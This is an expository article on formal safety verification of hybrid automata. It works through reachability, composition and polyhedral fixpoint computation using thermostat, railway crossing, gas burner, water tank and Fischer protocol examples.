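# Safety verification of hybrid automata and its closed-world assumption

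## Hybrid automata, their runs and the safety question

A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model of a machine whose state flows continuously as time passes and occasionally jumps. For example, when a thermostat controls a heater, the room's temperature changes smoothly, but the law it follows changes abruptly when the heater switches on or off. Cars, aircraft, power plants and implanted medical devices also combine continuous and abrupt change, because they use digital programs to control physical quantities through sensors and actuators. Engineers call such machines hybrid systems or cyber-physical systems.

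Computer scientists devised hybrid automata in the early 1990s to prove properties of computer-controlled machines, above all that a machine never enters a dangerous state. Cars show why such proofs are useful. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Krishna and Trivedi, 2015) reports that a premium car of the day had 70 to 100 control computers. It also lists recalls caused by faulty software, including those of 160,000 Toyota Prius cars that could suddenly stall and nearly 18,000 Jaguars in which the driver could not turn off the cruise control.

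Hybrid automata are still in use. In *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) present a tool for checking groups of cars or drones that react to one another. The tool compiles each traffic scenario into a hybrid automaton. They acknowledge that mainstream engineers have mostly not adopted this kind of verification, mainly because translating a design into a formal model by hand takes so much work.

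A proof about a hybrid automaton covers every history in the model, but no event that the modeller left out. Anyone who relies on the proof therefore makes a closed-world assumption that the model includes every kind of event that can affect safety. How strong that assumption is depends on what a hybrid automaton contains.

### The thermostat

*The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) opens with a thermostat that should keep a room between $m$ and $M$ degrees. The model has one real-valued variable, the temperature $x$, and two locations (discrete modes), "off" and "on".

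Each location has a flow, a law for how the variables change over time while the system stays there. With the heater off, $\dot{x} = -Kx$, where the constant $K$ depends on the room. The room loses heat in proportion to its temperature, as if it were zero degrees outside. With the heater on, $\dot{x} = K(h - x)$, where $h$ depends on the power of the heater. The temperature climbs towards $h$ and would settle there if the heater never went off.

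Two transitions connect the locations, and each has a guard, the condition under which the system may take it. The transition from off to on has the guard $x = m$, and the one from on to off has the guard $x = M$. A transition can also have a reset, which changes the variables instantly, but the thermostat needs none because the temperature doesn't jump when it switches.

A guard only permits a jump, so with guards alone the heater could stay off while the room cooled below $m$. The switch is forced by the location invariant, a condition that must hold for the system to stay in a location. The invariant is $x \geq m$ for off and $x \leq M$ for on. Once the temperature falls to $m$ with the heater off, further cooling would violate the invariant, so no more time can pass in that location and the system must jump.

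For example, suppose $K$ is 0.1 per hour, $h$ is 50 degrees, and the thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees and off at 22. The run starts at 22 degrees with the heater off. The temperature follows $x(t) = 22e^{-0.1t}$ and falls to 20 at $t = 10\ln(22/20) \approx 0.953$ hours, or 57 minutes. The heater then turns on. With $t$ measured from that moment, the temperature follows $x(t) = 50 - 30e^{-0.1t}$ and reaches 22 after $10\ln(30/28) \approx 0.690$ hours, or 41 minutes. The heater turns off and the system is back in its initial state, so the cycle repeats about every 99 minutes.

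### The definition

Alur and colleagues define a hybrid system as a list of six things, $H = (Loc, Var, Lab, Edg, Act, Inv)$.

- $Loc$ is a finite set of locations.
- $Var$ is a finite set of real-valued variables. A valuation $v$ assigns a number to each variable, and $V$ is the set of all valuations.
- $Lab$ is a finite set of synchronization labels, which are names that let two automata take a transition together. It always contains the stutter label $\tau$, for a step in which an automaton stands still.
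- $Edg$ is a finite set of transitions. A transition $(\ell, a, \mu, \ell')$ has a source location $\ell$, a label $a$, a target location $\ell'$ and a relation $\mu$ on valuations. The relation combines guard and reset: it contains the pair $(v, v')$ exactly when the system may jump with the values $v$ and land with the values $v'$. Every location also has a stutter transition that leads back to itself.
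- $Act$ gives each location a set of activities, which is the 1995 word for flows. An activity is a function $f$ from the nonnegative reals to $V$, so that $f(t)$ is the valuation after $t$ units of time.
- $Inv$ gives each location its location invariant, a set of valuations.

For the thermostat with the numbers above, the relation on the transition from off to on contains a single pair, in which $x$ is 20 both before and after the transition.

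The activities must also be time-invariant, which means that if $f$ belongs to a location, so does the function that starts from any later point of $f$ and continues as $f$ does. The law of motion may therefore depend on the state but not on absolute time. A house that cools faster at night fits the definition only if the modeller adds the time of day as another variable. Otherwise, the definition puts no limit on how complicated the activities, guards or invariants may be, which helps with modelling but makes computation harder.

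The six components do not include initial states. Alur and colleagues specify a set of these separately when proving a property. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) makes initial conditions part of the automaton, and its flows are conditions on the variables and their first derivatives. The difference is largely one of notation, but the choice of initial states matters to a safety claim because the same automaton can be safe from one set and unsafe from a larger one.

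### States, steps and runs

A state is a pair $(\ell, v)$ of a location and a valuation, such as (off, 21). It changes by two kinds of step.

A time step of length $t$ leads from $(\ell, v)$ to $(\ell, f(t))$, where $f$ is an activity of $\ell$ with $f(0) = v$. The invariant of $\ell$ must hold at every moment from 0 to $t$. A transition step leads from $(\ell, v)$ to $(\ell', v')$ and takes no time. It requires a transition from $\ell$ to $\ell'$ whose relation contains $(v, v')$, and each valuation must satisfy the invariant of its location.

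A run is a finite or infinite sequence in which each link is a time step (possibly of length zero) followed by a transition step. Here is the start of the thermostat's run, with durations in hours:

$$(\text{off}, 22) \xrightarrow{0.953} (\text{off}, 20) \rightarrow (\text{on}, 20) \xrightarrow{0.690} (\text{on}, 22) \rightarrow (\text{off}, 22) \rightarrow \cdots$$

The system is in two states at time 0.953, first (off, 20) and then (on, 20). Identifying a moment of a run therefore requires both the time and the number of jumps that have happened so far.

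A state s′ is reachable from a state s if some run starts in s and ends in s′. Every link of a run ends with a transition, so a run can end in a state where no proper jump happens only by stuttering there. For example, the thermostat reaches (off, 21) by cooling for 28 minutes and then stuttering. Every state that the system passes through during a flow therefore counts as reachable. Safety analysis needs this because a machine can do damage between two jumps.

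The thermostat above is time-deterministic in the sense of Alur and colleagues, meaning that it can flow in at most one way from each state. Its jumps leave no choice either, so a single initial state gives a single run. Henzinger has a looser version. The heater is initially off and the temperature is 20 degrees, with the same flows as in the numerical example. The heater may come on as soon as the temperature is below 19, and it must come on by the time the temperature reaches 18. Once on, it may go off above 21 and must go off by 22. The first switch can therefore happen at any time between about 31 and 63 minutes after the start, and every later switch also has a range of possible times, so one initial state has uncountably many runs.

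That looseness is deliberate. A real thermostat has a cheap sensor and a sticky relay, so the modeller does not know exactly when it will switch. The modeller therefore gives a range instead of guessing a number or a probability, and the automaton contains a run for every value in the range. A hybrid automaton attaches no likelihoods to its runs, so an unlikely sequence of late switches counts as much as an ordinary one. In the 2026 tool by Li and colleagues, a noisy sensor likewise returns the whole set of readings that the noise could produce, and a vehicle may change mode if any reading in the set satisfies the guard.

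### The safety question

A safety property is the claim that no state in a given bad set is reachable. For the looser thermostat, the bad set might be all states in which the room is colder than 18 degrees or warmer than 22.

It may seem that this replaces a claim about histories ("the room never gets too cold, whatever happens") with a weaker claim about states. The two are the same. If some history goes wrong, it passes through a bad state at some moment. Cut it off there, and what remains is a run that ends in a bad state, so that state is reachable. In the other direction, if a bad state is reachable then by definition some run arrives at it, and that run is a history that goes wrong. Alur and colleagues accordingly treat reachability as the central problem: a set of states contains everything the system can do if and only if nothing outside the set is reachable from an initial state.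 (Confusingly, they call such a set an invariant of the system. It is a fact to be proved about all the runs, whereas a location invariant is something the modeller writes down.)

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property forbids a "bad thing". If the bad thing happens, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that a good thing eventually happens, such as a request being answered. No finite part of a run can refute a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later.

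Some safety claims depend on the past as well as the present state. Suppose the heater must never stay on for more than an hour at a time. The current temperature alone doesn't show how long the heater has been on, so the modeller can add a clock $c$ that resets to 0 whenever the heater turns on and then counts the hours. The bad set becomes every state in which the heater is on and $c > 1$. (With switching at exactly 20 and 22, the clock never exceeds 0.69 while the heater is on.) Maler (2010), in *Amir Pnueli and the Dawn of Hybrid Systems*, describes the general method, which is to build a second automaton that detects violations, combine it with the model, and check whether a state that represents a violation is reachable.

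An engineer can test the looser thermostat by simulating it, for example with the first switch at 40 minutes and the next when the temperature hits 21.5. Each simulation checks only one of uncountably many runs, so even a thousand successes do not exclude a bad run. Maler notes that one can simulate any individual input but not all of them, and describes verification as the collection of methods for reasoning about all the behaviours at once.

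A short argument shows that the thermostat keeps the room between 18 and 22 degrees. The room starts at 20. While the heater is off, the temperature can only fall, so it cannot go above 22, and the location invariant keeps it from going below 18. While the heater is on, the temperature can only rise (as long as it is under 50), so it cannot go below 18, and the location invariant keeps it from going above 22. Jumps do not change the temperature. Every run consists of heater-on and heater-off periods joined by jumps, so no run leaves the range. The argument does not depend on when the heater switches, so it covers every possible timing.

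Both halves of that argument use a location invariant. The invariant $x \geq 18$ amounts to assuming that the heater comes on by the time the temperature falls to 18 degrees. The proof therefore does not cover a house where the heater fails to come on because the relay is dead.

Less drastic omissions can also make a safety claim false. If the relay in the strict thermostat, which switches at exactly 20 and 22 degrees, takes 15 minutes to act, the room cools to about 19.5 degrees before the heating starts and warms to about 22.7 before it stops. The claim that the room stays between 20 and 22 degrees, which was true of the model without the delay, is then false. Alur and colleagues include such a delay in their model of a water tank, where the pump responds two seconds after it is signalled.

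So the safety question is precise, but it is always about a particular automaton. It can be harder to answer than it was for a thermostat, and no algorithm can answer it for every hybrid automaton.

### Machines made of several parts

People usually model a large system such as a factory as separate parts with a rule for combining them, and many failures in real systems arise from the combination. Maler gives a small example without continuous variables, a coffee machine made of two automata that exchange messages. One handles the money and the other prepares the drinks. Each looks reasonable by itself, but the combined graph has a path on which the customer inserts a coin, asks for coffee, presses "cancel" while the coffee is already on its way, and gets the coffee as well as the coin back. An extra message that locks the cancel button once preparation begins fixes this.

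Alur and colleagues combine two hybrid automata $H_1$ and $H_2$ over the same variables into a product. A location of the product is a pair of locations, one from each component. An activity is available in the pair only if it belongs to both locations, and the location invariant of the pair is the intersection of the two. (If the components have no activity in common, time cannot pass there at all, which is one of the ways to end up with a defective model.)

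If a label belongs to both automata, one can take a transition with that label only if the other does so at the same instant. If a label belongs to only one of them, that automaton jumps while the other takes a stutter transition. In both cases, the change in the variables must satisfy the relations of both transitions.

Every run of the product is therefore also a run of each component, if we consider only that component's locations and the variables. Combining automata can remove runs but never adds any, so a safety property proved for one component still holds when others are added.

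Henzinger's standard example is a railway crossing modelled by three automata, one each for the train, the gate and the controller. The train approaches at 40 to 50 metres per second. At 1,000 metres from the gate it takes the transition "approach", which it shares with the controller, after which its speed may be anything from 30 to 50 metres per second. Within $u$ seconds of "approach", the controller takes the transition "lower", which it shares with the gate, and the gate closes at 9 degrees per second from its open position of 90 degrees. When the train is 100 metres past the gate it takes the transition "exit", and within $u$ seconds the controller signals the gate to rise. The track is a circle at least 2,000 metres long, so the train returns. The problem is to find the delays $u$ that guarantee the gate is fully closed whenever the train is within 10 metres of it.

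The fastest train takes 19.8 seconds to cover the relevant 990 metres, and the gate takes up to 10 seconds to close, which leaves the controller 9.8 seconds to act. An order to rise cannot arrive late and spoil the next closing, because after "exit" the train takes at least 18 seconds to get back to the 1,000-metre mark, and a controller that acts within 9.8 seconds has always issued the order by then. If the gate is still rising at that point, it has less far to come down. So the crossing is safe if and only if $u$ is at most 9.8.

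This example also shows that a system can pass a test and still be unsafe. If the controller takes 12 seconds, a test with a train at a steady 40 metres per second passes, because the gate is down after 22 seconds and the train comes within 10 metres of it after almost 25. At 50 metres per second, the train reaches that point while the gate is still about 20 degrees open.

The stuttering rule in the journal version of the paper appears to be wrong. When one automaton jumps alone, the others make a stutter transition, which keeps every variable of the whole system at its old value. Suppose we add a timer to the thermostat, with a variable $z$ that counts up and goes back to 0 whenever it reaches 1. The thermostat lacks the reset's label, so it stutters when the timer resets. The timer's relation takes $z$ from 1 to 0, but the thermostat's stutter keeps $z$ at 1. No change satisfies both, so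 the timer can never reset. The paper's own example of two processes that take turns by writing to a shared variable has the same problem. If the rule is read literally, neither process could ever write a new value while the other stood still.

A copy of the same paper by Alur and colleagues on a Princeton server has a different clause. Each location has a set of controlled variables, and a stutter transition keeps only those fixed. The thermostat controls $x$ but not $z$, so the timer can reset. The title page of this copy has the journal's page numbers, so the change looks like a later correction, although no note in the copy confirms this.

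The change corrects a slip and also makes a result about a single component much stronger, though harder to prove. Under the journal's clause, no outsider ever makes a variable jump when an automaton is considered by itself, whereas under the Princeton clause, a variable that the automaton does not control may jump at any time to any value that the location invariant permits. A proof about one component then holds whatever its partners do to the variables it does not control.

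Henzinger instead avoids the difficulty by giving each automaton its own variables and letting the automata affect one another only through shared events. When one automaton jumps alone, the other takes a time step of length zero. He remarks that other rules for combining automata can represent variables that several automata read or write.

Whichever rule one picks, the number of locations multiplies with every component added. The train has three locations, the controller three and the gate four, so their product has 36. Li and colleagues build only the combinations of modes that the vehicles enter, and they report checking a scenario with 7 vehicles and 37 modes in 90 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

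### Where the model came from

The hybrid automaton descends directly from the timed automaton of Rajeev Alur and David Dill, a finite graph with clocks that all run at rate 1. A timed automaton can express "the gate closes within ten seconds" but not a temperature or a distance. By 1991 there were many formalisms of that sort. In *Hybrid Systems*, a talk about the early years of the field, Alur recalls a workshop that June in Mook, the Netherlands, where people argued about how to add continuous motion to them. The challenge problem was to determine whether a cat catches a mouse when the two start from different places at different times and run at different speeds.

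Oded Maler, Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli answered with phase transition systems at the same workshop. Maler, who had been Pnueli's doctoral student, recalls coming across reports from MIT in which Rodney Brooks proposed building robots out of many simple interacting behaviours. He asked Pnueli how anyone could specify and verify what such robots would do. The two wrote a research proposal called *Systematic Development of Robots*, which failed to win support, and Maler moved to France. The interest in autonomous machines was therefore there from the beginning, although the examples in the early papers are mostly heaters, tanks and trains.

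In a phase transition system, each transition has an upper bound on how long it can stay available before the system has to take it. Hybrid automata use location invariants for this purpose. According to Alur, the proof rules for phase transition systems required explicit solutions of the differential equations, and a person had to find the argument. *Hybrid Automata* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1993), presented at a workshop in Lyngby, Denmark, in October 1992, introduced the new model and two procedures that a computer could carry out. The procedures might run forever, but any answer they gave was correct, and they did finish on many of the examples that people had brought to the workshop.

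Alur, Costas Courcoubetis, Thomas Henzinger and Pei-Hsin Ho wrote that paper. They wrote the 1995 paper with five researchers from the VERIMAG laboratory in Grenoble, Nicolas Halbwachs, Xavier Nicollin, Alfredo Olivero, Joseph Sifakis and Sergio Yovine. Alur was then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, Courcoubetis at the University of Crete, and Henzinger and Ho at Cornell. The 1995 paper is, by its own description, essentially a synthesis of three earlier ones, and it drew on two software tools, KRONOS from Grenoble and HYTECH from Cornell.

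Alur and colleagues' verification algorithms apply only to linear hybrid automata, a subclass of the automata they define. In a linear hybrid automaton, every variable changes at a constant rate within each location and all the conditions are linear. Their thermostat example falls outside this class because its curves are exponential.

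## Computing the reachable states of a linear hybrid automaton

Constant rates are a heavy restriction, but they let a computer try to work out every state that a linear hybrid automaton can reach. The computer starts with the whole set of initial states, rather than following runs one at a time. It finds every state that can come next, adds those to the set and repeats. If a round adds nothing new, the set contains all the reachable states, and the safety property holds if none of them is bad.

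### Moving whole sets of states

Each round has two halves because a run alternates between flows and jumps. For the flows, take a location $\ell$ and a set $P$ of valuations. The forward time closure of $P$ contains every valuation that the system can get to from $P$ by staying in $\ell$ and letting time pass. If $k_\ell$ lists the rates of the variables in $\ell$, a valuation $v$ becomes $v + t k_\ell$ after $t$ units of time, so

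$$\langle P \rangle^{\nearrow}_\ell = \{\, v + t k_\ell : v \in P,\ t \geq 0,\ \text{and } Inv(\ell) \text{ holds all the way from } v \text{ to } v + t k_\ell \,\}.$$

For the jumps, take a transition $e$ with relation $\mu$. The postcondition of $P$ contains every valuation in which the system can land when it takes $e$ from somewhere in $P$:

$$\text{post}_e[P] = \{\, v' : (v, v') \in \mu \text{ for some } v \in P \,\}.$$

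Both operations extend from valuations to sets of states by working through the locations and transitions one by one. If $I$ is the set of initial states, the set of reachable states is the smallest $X$ that satisfies

$$X = \langle I \cup \text{post}[X] \rangle^{\nearrow}.$$

A state is reachable if the system can get to it by letting time pass (possibly no time) after starting in an initial state or jumping from a reachable one. The definition requires the smallest set because a set that also contained unreachable states that lead to one another in a cycle could satisfy the equation too.

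This is a fixpoint equation, because applying the right-hand side to the solution gives the solution back. Alur and colleagues solve it by successive approximation, starting with $X_0 = \langle I \rangle^{\nearrow}$ and computing $X_{n+1} = X_n \cup \langle \text{post}[X_n] \rangle^{\nearrow}$. The set $X_n$ contains the states that the system can reach with at most $n$ jumps. If $X_{n+1} = X_n$, further rounds add no states, so the computation stops.

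If a bad state is reachable, some run gets there after finitely many jumps, so some $X_n$ contains it and the computer will find it, given enough time and memory. If no bad state is reachable, the computer can confirm this only if the rounds stop adding states, which might never happen.

### Why the sets stay simple

This computation is useful only if the sets stay simple enough to store, and in a linear hybrid automaton they do. A convex polyhedron is the set of valuations that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities such as $x + 2y \leq 5$. It may be bounded, like a box or a line segment, or unbounded. If the initial states form a finite union of convex polyhedra in each location, then so does every $X_n$.

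A jump takes a polyhedron of states to another polyhedron. The guard consists of linear inequalities, and adding linear inequalities to a polyhedron leaves a polyhedron. The reset replaces the old value of a variable with a linear expression. Discarding the old value projects the polyhedron, like casting its shadow, and the projection is also a polyhedron.

For flows, we need to check whether, for a given $v'$, some $t \geq 0$ puts $v' - t k_\ell$ in $P$. Since $t$ is multiplied only by constants, each inequality that describes $P$ gives a lower bound on $t$, gives an upper bound on $t$, or does not involve $t$. A suitable $t$ exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds an upper bound. Writing out these comparisons gives a list of linear inequalities without $t$. This method fails for the thermostat because $t$ appears inside an exponential.

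The later definition of a linear hybrid automaton lets rates vary within constant bounds, and the sets are still polyhedra. Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi explain in *HyTech* that this is because a straight line can replace any curve that the system follows within a location. In their example, a temperature starts at 2 degrees and rises at between 2 and 4 degrees per minute. The real curve may bend, but its average rate also lies between 2 and 4, so a steady rise at that rate reaches the same temperature in the same time. After $t$ minutes the temperature can be anything from $2 + 2t$ to $2 + 4t$, which makes a wedge when plotted against time. The straight line also respects the location invariant if the invariant is convex, because a line between two points of a convex set stays inside the set.

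In *Symbolic Analysis of Linear Hybrid Automata*, Frehse, Giacobbe and Zaffanella describe how current programs compute such wedges. A program can store a polyhedron as a list of inequalities, or as a list of corner points together with the directions in which the polyhedron extends to infinity. The second form makes it very easy to compute the states reached as time passes. The program adds the possible rates to the list of directions, then keeps only the part of the result that satisfies the location invariant.

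### The leaking gas burner

Alur and colleagues took their main worked example, a gas burner that sometimes leaks, from Zhou Chaochen, Tony Hoare and Anders Ravn, who had proved it safe in a logic for reasoning about durations. Each leak stops within 1 second, and no new leak starts for at least 30 seconds after that. The claim to prove is that in any interval of 60 seconds or more, the burner leaks for at most one twentieth of the time.

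The automaton has two locations, 1 for leaking and 2 for not leaking, and three variables. The clock $x$ measures the time since the system entered its current location, and the clock $y$ measures the total time. The stopwatch $z$ measures the total leaking time, so its rate is 1 in location 1 and 0 in location 2. Location 1 has the invariant $x \leq 1$. The system may move from location 1 to location 2 at any moment, but it may return only when $x \geq 30$. Both transitions reset $x$ to 0. The system starts in location 1 with all three variables at 0. The bad states are those with $y \geq 60$ and $20z > y$.

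Every run starts at the beginning of a leak, but checking these runs is enough. An interval that starts partway through a leak matches a run whose first leak is short. An interval that starts during a pause contains no more leakage than one of the same length that starts when the pause ends.

Here are the states that each of the first rounds adds:

- **No jumps, location 1:** $x = y = z$ and $0 \leq x \leq 1$. The first leak is in progress.
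- **One jump, location 2:** $y = x + z$, $x \geq 0$ and $0 \leq z \leq 1$. The first leak lasted $z$ seconds, and $x$ seconds have passed since.
- **Two jumps, location 1:** $0 \leq x \leq 1$, $0 \leq z - x \leq 1$ and $y \geq z + 30$. A second leak is in progress.
- **Three jumps, location 2:** $x \geq 0$, $0 \leq z \leq 2$ and $y \geq x + z + 30$.

In the step from one jump to two, the guard keeps only the states with $x \geq 30$, and since $y = x + z$, these have $y \geq z + 30$. The reset then sets $x$ to 0. During the new leak, all three variables grow by the same amount, which equals $x$ because $x$ started from 0. The earlier leakage is therefore $z - x$, which lies between 0 and 1. The inequality $y \geq z + 30$ still holds because $y$ and $z$ grow at the same rate.

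The pattern continues. After $i$ complete pauses, where $i$ is at least 1, the reachable states are

$$\text{location 1:}\quad 0 \leq x \leq 1,\quad 0 \leq z - x \leq i,\quad y \geq 30i + z$$

$$\text{location 2:}\quad x \geq 0,\quad 0 \leq z \leq i + 1,\quad y \geq 30i + x + z.$$

The total time is the leakage time plus the pause time. Each complete pause lasts at least 30 seconds, and each leak lasts at most 1 second.

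No bad state is reachable, because $z \leq i + 1$ and $y \geq 30i + z$ in both locations. If $i$ is 2 or more, then $19z \leq 19i + 19 \leq 30i$, so $20z \leq 30i + z \leq y$. If $i$ is 0 or 1, then $20z$ is at most 40, which is less than 60.

But the computer did not get there by itself. Alur and colleagues recognised the pattern and proved it by induction. The rounds themselves go on for ever, because each additional leak makes another second of leakage possible, and so there are always states that no earlier round contained. (They list the burner among the examples on which the procedure terminates. That is true when it runs backwards, as described next, but not when it runs forwards.)

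They also condense the infinitely many cases into a single formula, in which location 1 has the condition $y + 30x \geq 31z$. Their derivation treats $i$ as any real number, so the formula also admits some unreachable states. For example, it admits the state in which a new leak begins at 20 seconds after half a second of earlier leakage ($x = 0$, $y = 20$, $z = 0.5$), although no second leak can begin before 30 seconds have passed. The proof still holds because all reachable states satisfy the formula and the formula implies the safety claim.

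### Working backwards from the bad states

One can also start from the bad states and find everything that leads to them. The backward time closure contains the states from which the system can flow into a given set, and the precondition, written pre, contains those from which it can jump into the set. If $R$ is the bad set, the states from which the system can reach it form the smallest solution of

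$$X = \langle R \cup \text{pre}[X] \rangle^{\swarrow},$$

where the arrow now stands for the backward closure. The system is safe if this set contains no initial state. The sets are again finite unions of polyhedra.

The quantity $20z - y$ is positive exactly when the burner has leaked for more than a twentieth of the elapsed time. It rises by 19 for each second of leaking and falls by 1 for each second without a leak. The longest possible leak, one second, followed by the shortest possible pause, 30 seconds, therefore changes it by $19 - 30 = -11$.

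The table gives the conditions that each round finds for the start of a leak (location 1 with $x = 0$). If a state meets both conditions in some row, the system can reach a bad state from it.

| Round | Condition on $20z - y$ | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | greater than −19 | $y \geq 59$ |
| 1 | greater than −19 | $z > 2$ |
| 2 and 3 | greater than −8 | $z > 1$ |
| 4 and 5 | greater than 3 | $z > 0$ |
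| 6 | greater than 14 | $z > -1$ |

In round 0, the leak that is just starting reaches a bad state directly. It can raise $20z - y$ by at most 19, and it has at most 1 second to bring $y$ up to 60. Each further cycle of leak and pause makes the condition on $20z - y$ stricter by 11, because $20z - y$ falls by at least that much over the cycle. It also loosens the condition on $z$ by 1, because the extra leak can add up to 1 second to $z$.

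The initial state has $y = 0$, $z = 0$ and $20z - y = 0$. It fails the condition on $y$ in round 0, the conditions on $z$ in rounds 1 to 3, and the condition on $20z - y$ from round 4 onwards. Round 7 adds no new states, since all its states already satisfy the conditions of round 6. So the computation stops after seven rounds (0 to 6), without a person having to guess a pattern, and the burner is safe.

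Forward analysis accumulates every possible history of the burner, including hours of uneventful operation. Backward analysis considers only histories that end in an unsafe state, and a burner that loses 11 in every cycle can reach such a state only if it starts with a high value. For other systems the forward analysis terminates instead, and for some neither does.

### When the rounds never end

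The iteration may never end because linear inequalities can contain infinitely many different numbers. In a timed automaton, each inequality compares a clock, or the difference between two clocks, with one of finitely many constants, so there are only finitely many inequalities and the iteration must end. Henzinger and colleagues describe losing this guarantee as a tradeoff for the more general model.

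They are not troubled that the computation may never end. If it has used up the available memory, they write, it is of little value to know that it would have finished with unlimited resources. Sometimes the user can also force it to end without losing anything. In one of their examples, the claim is that a heater is on for less than two thirds of the first 60 minutes. Nothing after minute 60 matters to the claim, so they tell the computer to follow runs only up to that point, and the iteration ends after 73 rounds.

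Where no such shortcut exists, one can deliberately compute a set larger than the reachable one. Alur and colleagues do this with two methods from abstract interpretation, a theory Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed for analysing ordinary programs.

The first method replaces the union of polyhedra at each location with its convex hull, the smallest convex polyhedron that contains them all. After many rounds a location may have hundreds of polyhedra, and the computation can stop only after checking that one union of polyhedra lies inside another, which is hard. The convex hull leaves one polyhedron per location, but it also includes any points in the gaps between the original polyhedra.

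The convex hull alone does not guarantee that the computation ends, because a single polyhedron can keep growing, so we also need widening. Widening keeps only those inequalities of the last round's polyhedron that the new one also satisfies. Suppose the old set is $0 \leq y \leq x$ with $x + y \leq 4$, and the new one is $0 \leq y \leq x$ with $x + y \leq 6$. The bound on $x + y$ has moved once and may move again, so widening drops it and leaves $0 \leq y \leq x$. The computation must stop because a polyhedron has only finitely many inequalities to drop. It is enough to widen at one location on each loop of the automaton's graph.

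For the burner, the user chooses location 1 for widening. The first step again gives the sets for the first leak ($x = y = z$, with $x$ at most 1) and the pause after it.

In the second step, the system re-enters location 1 with $x = 0$, some leakage $z$ between 0 and 1, and $y \geq z + 30$. The convex hull joins these states to the starting point, where everything is 0. The corner with the most leakage for its time is $y = 31$, $z = 1$, and the line to it from the starting point is $y = 31z$, so the hull satisfies $y \geq 31z$. After $x$ seconds of leaking this becomes $31z \leq 30x + y$. The hull also satisfies $z - x \leq 1$, a bound that would be 2 in the next round and 3 in the one after. Widening removes it. It keeps $31z \leq 30x + y$, which the first leak satisfied too (with equality, as $x = y = z$ there). The results are

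$$\text{location 1:}\quad 0 \leq x \leq 1,\quad x \leq z,\quad 31z \leq 30x + y$$

$$\text{location 2:}\quad x \geq 0,\quad z \geq 0,\quad x + z \leq y,\quad x + 31z \leq y + 30.$$

The third step reproduces these sets, so the computation has converged. Both sets satisfy $31z \leq y + 30$, which implies $20z \leq y$ whenever $y$ is at least $600/11$, or about 54.5 seconds. The claim about 60 seconds therefore holds. The computation took 0.2 seconds on a Sun workstation. For location 1, it gives the set described by the condensed formula that Alur and colleagues had derived by induction.

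### What an approximate answer is worth

A set obtained in this way is an overapproximation, which contains every reachable state and possibly others. If it contains no bad state, then no reachable state is bad, and the proof is as valid as one that uses the exact set. If it does contain a bad state, that state may be unreachable.

For example, in the burner model no new leak begins between 10 and 25 seconds after the start, because the first pause lasts at least 30 seconds. But the widened set for location 1 contains the state $x = 0$, $y = 20$, $z = 0.5$, in which a leak begins at 20 seconds, so the analysis cannot confirm the property and raises a false alarm.

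An alarm therefore needs checking. Frehse and colleagues point out that the approximation isn't needed along any one path, meaning a fixed finite sequence of locations. A run can follow a given path to a bad state if and only if a finite list of linear inequalities has a solution, which a computer can determine exactly. A solution is a real counterexample. If there is none, the computer can use the failure to refine the approximation where it was too coarse and try again. This method, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, is now standard, but it may repeat forever.

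### Splitting the states into blocks

The methods so far expand a set until it stops growing. Another method starts with the whole state space and divides it into blocks. Alur and colleagues demonstrate it on the water tank mentioned earlier, whose pump responds 2 seconds after a signal.

The water level $y$ should stay between 1 and 12 inches. It rises by 1 inch per second when the pump is on and falls by 2 inches per second when it is off. A monitor signals the pump to stop when the level reaches 10 inches and to start when it reaches 5, and a clock $x$ measures the time since the last signal. The automaton therefore needs four locations:

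- **Location 0:** the pump is on, until $y = 10$.
- **Location 1:** the pump is still on although the monitor has told it to stop, until $x = 2$.
- **Location 2:** the pump is off, until $y = 5$.
- **Location 3:** the pump is still off although the monitor has told it to start, until $x = 2$.

The water rises from 1 inch to 10 in 9 seconds, then to 12 during the delay. It falls to 5 in 3.5 seconds and to 1 during the next delay, and the cycle repeats every 16.5 seconds. The level just reaches both limits, so the monitor has no margin.

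A block is stable if, whenever one of its states can reach another block by a flow and a jump, all of its states can. If every block is stable, the partition is a bisimulation, and a computer can search the finite graph of blocks instead of the individual states. The procedure starts with a coarse partition and splits unstable blocks until every block reachable from the initial states is stable.

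For the tank it begins with eight blocks, two for each location, one with the levels from 1 to 12 and the other with the bad levels. Location 2 needs a split at 5 inches, because below that level the location invariant fails and the system cannot go on to location 3. This forces a split in location 1, where a state has $2 - x$ seconds left before the pump stops and so will enter location 2 at level $y + 2 - x$. The computer has to separate the states for which that level is between 5 and 12, namely those with $3 \leq y - x \leq 10$. (The printed upper bound is 12, apparently by mistake.) In the same way it separates the states of location 3 that will re-enter location 0 at a level between 1 and 10, namely those with $5 \leq y + 2x \leq 14$.

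The procedure ends with 14 blocks and marks 6 as reachable. Two of the 6 contain only states that break a location invariant, so no run enters them. The other 4, one for each location, form a cycle. None of the 6 contains a bad level, so the level stays between 1 and 12 inches.

The iteration with widening gives the same verdict in 0.4 seconds, so for this question the partition is only an alternative. The advantage of the partition is that its finished graph can be used in place of the whole infinite system to answer further questions. But the graph exists only if finitely many blocks are enough. For many linear hybrid automata they aren't, and the splitting never stops.

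### Letting the computer find the condition

So far every number in the model has been fixed, but an engineer often wants to know which numbers would make a design safe. Alur and colleagues show how to ask this question using a protocol by Michael Fischer that prevents two computer processes from using a shared resource at the same time.

The processes share a variable $k$, which is 0 when the resource is free. Process 1 waits until $k$ is 0, writes 1 into it, waits again, and checks whether $k$ is still 1. If so, it uses the resource and then sets $k$ back to 0; otherwise, it starts again. Process 2 does the same with the number 2. Writing takes at most $a$ units of time and the wait before the check lasts at least $b$, each measured by the process's own clock.

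Both processes can end up using the resource at once if one is slow to write. Suppose both read $k$ as 0. Process 2 writes its number, waits, finds that $k$ is still 2 and starts using the resource. Process 1 then finishes writing its own number, waits, finds that $k$ is still 1 and starts using the resource too. This cannot happen if the wait is longer than the slowest write.

To let the computer work that out, the modeller makes $a$ and $b$ variables with rate 0 that no transition changes, so they keep their initial values. The computer includes them in its inequalities like any other variables. After 0.3 seconds of computation, the inequalities for the locations in which both processes use the resource included $a \geq b$, so the protocol can fail only if a write may take as long as the wait.

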